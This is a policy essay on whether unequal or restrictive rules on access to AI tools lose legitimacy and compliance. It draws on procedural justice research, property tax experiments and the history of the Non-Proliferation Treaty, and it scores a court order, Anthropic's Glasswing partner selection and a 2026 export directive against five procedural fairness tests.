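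A rule is unfair in outcome if it leaves some people with much less than others for no good reason. It is unfair in procedure if its maker hides the criteria, gives no reasons, consults nobody affected or allows no appeal. A lottery for free AI accounts has a fair procedure but leaves most applicants with nothing. If an official secretly gave the accounts to the poorest laboratories instead, the outcome might be fairer but the procedure would be unfair.

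### Evidence from police and courts

*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler 1990) reports telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate were more likely to comply with the law, and they judged legitimacy largely by whether officials followed fair procedures. They cared less about winning than about whether officials were neutral and honest, listened to them, and treated them with dignity. If this holds for AI rules, a litigant may still accept an order not to use a chatbot if the judge listened to him and explained the order.

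Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, admired the study but doubted that fair procedure can make up for every bad outcome. Revolutionary leaders talk mostly about unjust distribution, and a government whose citizens are "too short of potatoes" may gain little by letting them complain. A litigant who could lose his house may likewise care more about being denied an AI tool than about how politely he was refused.

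*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies from several countries, most of them about police. The average correlation was 0.47 between fair procedure and legitimacy, but only 0.14 between legitimacy and compliance. If half of a population thinks the law is legitimate and half of the population complies, a correlation of 0.14 means that 57% of those who think it legitimate comply, against 43% of the others. If fair procedure affects compliance only through legitimacy, the correlation between them is about 0.07 (0.47 × 0.14), which in a similar example is a difference of 7 percentage points.

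Even these modest numbers may not show cause and effect. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that nobody has plausibly shown that fair treatment by police makes people obey the law. Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, explain that the link could run backwards, because people who already respect the police may judge the same treatment to be fairer, and people who obey the law may think better of those who enforce it. Walters and Bolger describe a study that fits this objection. Among young men with long records of delinquency, beliefs about legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought procedures were at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict later beliefs about legitimacy.

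The evidence linking legitimacy to compliance is stronger than the evidence linking fair procedure directly to compliance. When Walters and Bolger looked only at studies that followed people over time, the link with legitimacy held but the direct link did not. Randomised experiments help show which way causation runs. Posch, in a doctoral thesis that draws on a Scottish police trial and several experiments with online volunteers, finds that fair procedure does have a causal role. But online volunteers can mostly only report what they would do.

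Nagin and Telep are most sceptical that legitimacy matters for crimes that are wrong in themselves, such as assault, which most people avoid whatever they think of the police. Many people would see nothing wrong with pasting a personnel file into a chatbot if no rule forbade it, so legitimacy may matter more for AI restrictions than for serious crime. Nagin and Telep also think fair treatment has value even if it doesn't reduce crime.

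Thacher argues in *The Limits of Procedural Justice* that tactics for gaining compliance need moral scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. An AI company could win acceptance for an unjust allocation by publishing clear criteria and answering every applicant politely.

### Evidence from taxes

Tax studies are more useful on unequal burdens, because governments charge people different amounts and researchers can see who pays. *Greener on the Other Side* (Best, Caloi and colleagues, 2025) studies Manaus, a Brazilian city that sets property tax partly by which of 63 sectors a house stands in, so identical houses on the same street can get different bills. Compliance was 8% lower on the more expensive side of a boundary, where bills were 13% higher on average. The paper attributes about half of the drop to the inequity and the rest to the size of the bill, though a later version puts the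 inequity's share at roughly 40%. The inequity reduced compliance on the more expensive side but did not increase it on the cheaper side.

A 2023 reform in Tres de Febrero, a suburb of Buenos Aires, cut property tax for poorer households by about 30% and raised it for richer ones by about 15%. In *From Flat to Fair?*, Ajzenman, Cruces and colleagues (2024) had the municipality tell some households only about their own bill and others about everybody's. Poor households that learned of the increase for the rich saw the system as fairer, and their compliance rose by 0.8 percentage points. Rich households that learned of the cut for the poor also saw the system as fairer, but their compliance did not rise. The results were similar a year later.

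The answers of the rich households in Tres de Febrero are a reason to distrust surveys on this subject. *How does the progressivity of taxes and government transfers impact people's willingness* (Hoy, 2022) found that over 30,000 people in eight developing countries said they were more willing to pay tax after learning that the system was progressive, and less willing after learning that it was not. Some of them might have behaved like those rich households when their taxes were due.

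Homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, can legally appeal against their property tax, and 49% of the richest 1% did so in 2021, compared with 8% of those with homes worth $200,000 to $249,999. In an experiment reported in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) told a random half of 3,681 homeowners how often the richest appeal. Homeowners who came to believe that the rich appeal more often thought the gap more unfair, but were no more likely to appeal themselves. Each extra $100 of expected savings, however, raised the chance of an appeal by 1.3 percentage points. The researchers asked 84 experts for predictions beforehand, and 70% expected learning about the rich to increase appeals.

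Appeals are legal, so the Dallas result does not directly test disobedience, but it may still explain which AI rules people will resent enough to break. In Manaus the city charged similar people different amounts, while in Dallas everyone had the same right to appeal and the rich used it more. A court order with identical conditions for both sides resembles the Dallas case, and a ban on foreign users resembles the Manaus case. On this reading, limits based on nationality are more likely to reduce compliance than contract conditions are, though nobody has tested this for AI.

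People also seem to accept unequal rules more readily when they know the reason for them. *Paying Your Fair Share* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2024) found that American homeowners who believed others paid higher property tax rates were less likely to appeal their own taxes. They were willing to pay 43 cents more for every extra dollar that the average household paid. In a separate survey, people tolerated others' lower rates better when they learned the reason was disability or old age. A clinic might likewise accept a power company's earlier access to a hacking model if it knew how many people depend on that company.

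A lighter burden on the poor can also raise compliance without changing what people think of the rules. In *Does Progressivity Raise Tax Capacity?* (2026), Tourek, Laroche and colleagues randomly assigned neighbourhoods in a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo to a progressive or a proportional property tax. The progressive tax raised 56% more revenue. Because the design changed people's own bills, affordability may explain much of the result. Similarly, a cheap approved tool may reduce unapproved AI use among people who never objected to the rule.

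### Litigants, companies and countries

These findings apply best to self-represented litigants and employees, who decide for themselves whether to obey an authority, as Tyler's respondents did. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, extend the theory to public health rules and warn that threats can weaken people's own commitment to a rule. But most of the evidence concerns repeated dealings with police, while a litigant may meet a judge only once, with much at stake.

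Legitimacy explains less about whether companies obey, because lawyers, insurers and customers all influence the decision, and most of them think about penalties and contracts. Anthropic objected in public to the June order on foreign nationals but obeyed it the same day. The expected penalty (pS) was so large that legitimacy (L) hardly mattered. Legitimacy matters more for employees, who can use a chatbot on their own phones.

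Countries have no police above them and can usually leave a treaty, so legitimacy might be expected to matter most for them.

### What people think of unequal AI access

There seems to be no direct test of either claim for AI. No published experiment has measured whether people obey a restriction after being told that others can meet it and they cannot. The closest survey result comes from BlackFog, which asked whether employees accept unapproved use when they have no approved option. Respondents might have given the same answers if nobody had an approved option.

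Documented complaints about unequal rules are easier to find than documented cases of people breaking rules because they are unfair. Archie Morgan complained of an unfair technological gap, but his reasons for refusing to name his AI tool were different. Germany's central bank president and Z.ai both criticised restricted access without breaking any rule. Someone who breaks a rule because it is unfair has good reason not to announce it, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such people don't exist.

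An employer that has bought an approved AI tool for some departments could run the missing experiment. It could tell a random half of the remaining staff about the purchase, then compare how often each half visits consumer chatbots on its network. Neither half would have the tool, so any difference would come from knowing about the inequality.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows how long an openly unequal safety rule can last. It recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

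Many non-nuclear states think the five nuclear powers recognized by the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty have broken their side of the bargain. The five have dismantled most of their Cold War arsenals but still own more than 10,000 warheads. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final statement. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and none of the five has joined it. India, which refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has long called it discriminatory.

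About 190 countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal rules. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea is the only country to have left and then tested a nuclear bomb. Many members have resented the treaty for half a century, but they have rarely broken it.

Self-interest explains much of this. A country that gives up nuclear weapons gains if its neighbours do the same, so the treaty protects the countries it restricts. Most members never wanted nuclear weapons or could not have afforded them. Some, such as Germany and Japan, rely on American protection. International inspectors check nuclear material, which reassures each member that the others are keeping their promise. In the model, most countries give up little by obeying, so they obey even when L is low.

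States that resent a rule as unfair may keep their existing promises but refuse new ones. Brazil has refused to accept stricter nuclear inspections, partly on the grounds that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Similarly, countries excluded from AI systems could obey the access limits but decline to share reports of attacks or to accept inspections of their own AI developers.

The comparison with AI fails in several places:

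- **Daily cost.** A country without a bomb can still run its hospitals and banks normally. A country without the best AI models gives up something its hospitals and banks could use every day.
- **Consent.** Non-nuclear states signed a treaty and got promises in exchange. Countries missing from an AI company's list signed nothing and got no promise.
- **Duration of the advantage.** Enriching uranium takes years and large factories, while anyone can download an open-weight model about half a year behind the best.
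- **Inspection.** Inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody can count the copies of a file.

The lower daily burden and the promises helped hold the nuclear treaty together, so an AI regime that is just as unequal would probably be less durable. But AI companies can widen access as defences improve, as Anthropic did during 2026, whereas the treaty permanently fixed its list of nuclear powers.

### A procedural test for three AI decisions

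Procedural fairness can be checked even where its effect on behaviour is unknown. The table applies five tests of fairness to the Morgan order, Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners from April to June, and the June export directive.

| Test | Morgan order | Choice of Glasswing partners | June directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | In outline | None |
| Reasons | Detailed | General | No details in the letter |
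| Consistency | Same clause for both parties | Hard for outsiders to check | Two models covered, though others could reportedly do the same |
| Appeal | Objection to a district judge | None announced | None known |
| Outside review | Higher courts | None known | None known |

The Morgan order does best on legitimacy. The US District Court for the District of Colorado responded to both sides' proposals and opened its ruling with a plain-language summary for the plaintiff. Rule 72 of the federal civil rules gives a party 14 days to take objections to a magistrate judge's order to a district judge. Consistency across courts is weaker, since a litigant in Minnesota or Kansas may face a different AI rule.

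Even so, an appeal takes a fixed amount of work, which can make the right to appeal easier for the richer party to use. Writing an objection within 14 days is routine for V2X's lawyers but hard for someone without a lawyer.

Anthropic published its basis for choosing partners. It said in its June announcement that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that each partner had to meet its security requirements. It planned to prioritise infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers in later rounds. An organisation could guess from this how likely it was to be chosen, but the announcement included no application form and no way to challenge a refusal.

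Consistency is the most doubtful point. According to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, the EU's cybersecurity agency had no access at launch, while the UK's AI institute did, and weeks of negotiation followed. If so, access depended partly on who could negotiate. The programme later published criteria, which fixes part of the problem, but its rules still provide no independent appeal.

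An appeals process could run with a small staff, although Anthropic could reasonably say that it had to act fast in April and that a full hearing for everyone is impossible. Suppose 200,000 organisations apply, Anthropic refuses 10% of them, half of those appeal, and an independent reviewer spends an hour on each case. The appeals would take 10,000 hours a year, or about five full-time reviewers.

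The June directive does worst. The government gave foreign users no explanation, and its letter to Anthropic gave no details, according to the company. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted the limits after reviewing the security concerns, but this wasn't an outside review, because the department was responsible for the restriction. An emergency can justify giving reasons late, and the episode lasted only 18 days. But giving written reasons within a few days would have taken little effort, and the tax research suggests that people tolerate unequal treatment better when they know why it exists.

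A rule can score well and still have an unfair outcome. The Morgan order scores better than the Glasswing selection, but it gives Morgan no substitute for the tools he lost, while outsiders benefited when Glasswing's partners repaired shared software.

### When lax rules lose support

Complaints about unfairness come mostly from people a restriction stops from using AI. A weak rule can also lose legitimacy among the people it fails to protect. If the witness statements from V2X's investigation leaked through a litigant's chatbot, the witnesses might well refuse to speak to the next investigation. They would have good reason to blame the court, because it had required them to trust a stranger's choice of software.

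The harm from lax rules often falls on poorer people too. If a future testing law exempted small hospitals, those hospitals would save money, but their patients would have less protection than patients at large ones. Critics who compare only the hospitals would see a narrower gap, even though the gap in patient protection had arguably widened.

A lax rule once damaged nuclear cooperation. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main supplier countries agreed on stricter export controls. Countries that had done nothing wrong then faced closer checks when they wanted the same technology.

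It is uncertain how much legitimacy an authority loses when its protection is lax. *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* (Sunshine and Tyler, 2003) used two surveys of New Yorkers to compare possible sources of police legitimacy, including fair procedure and success in fighting crime, and found that fair procedure mattered most. This suggests that people forgive some failures of protection if officials treat them properly, but surveys of residents in general may be a poor guide to how the victims of a particular failure react.

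Rule-makers are also likely to hear about the two kinds of unfairness at different times. A litigant who loses his chatbot knows on the day of the order and can file an objection. A witness may not learn for years, if ever, that a provider kept her statement. A court that judged its rules by the complaints it received would therefore tend to make them too lax, and would discover the mistake only after a leak.
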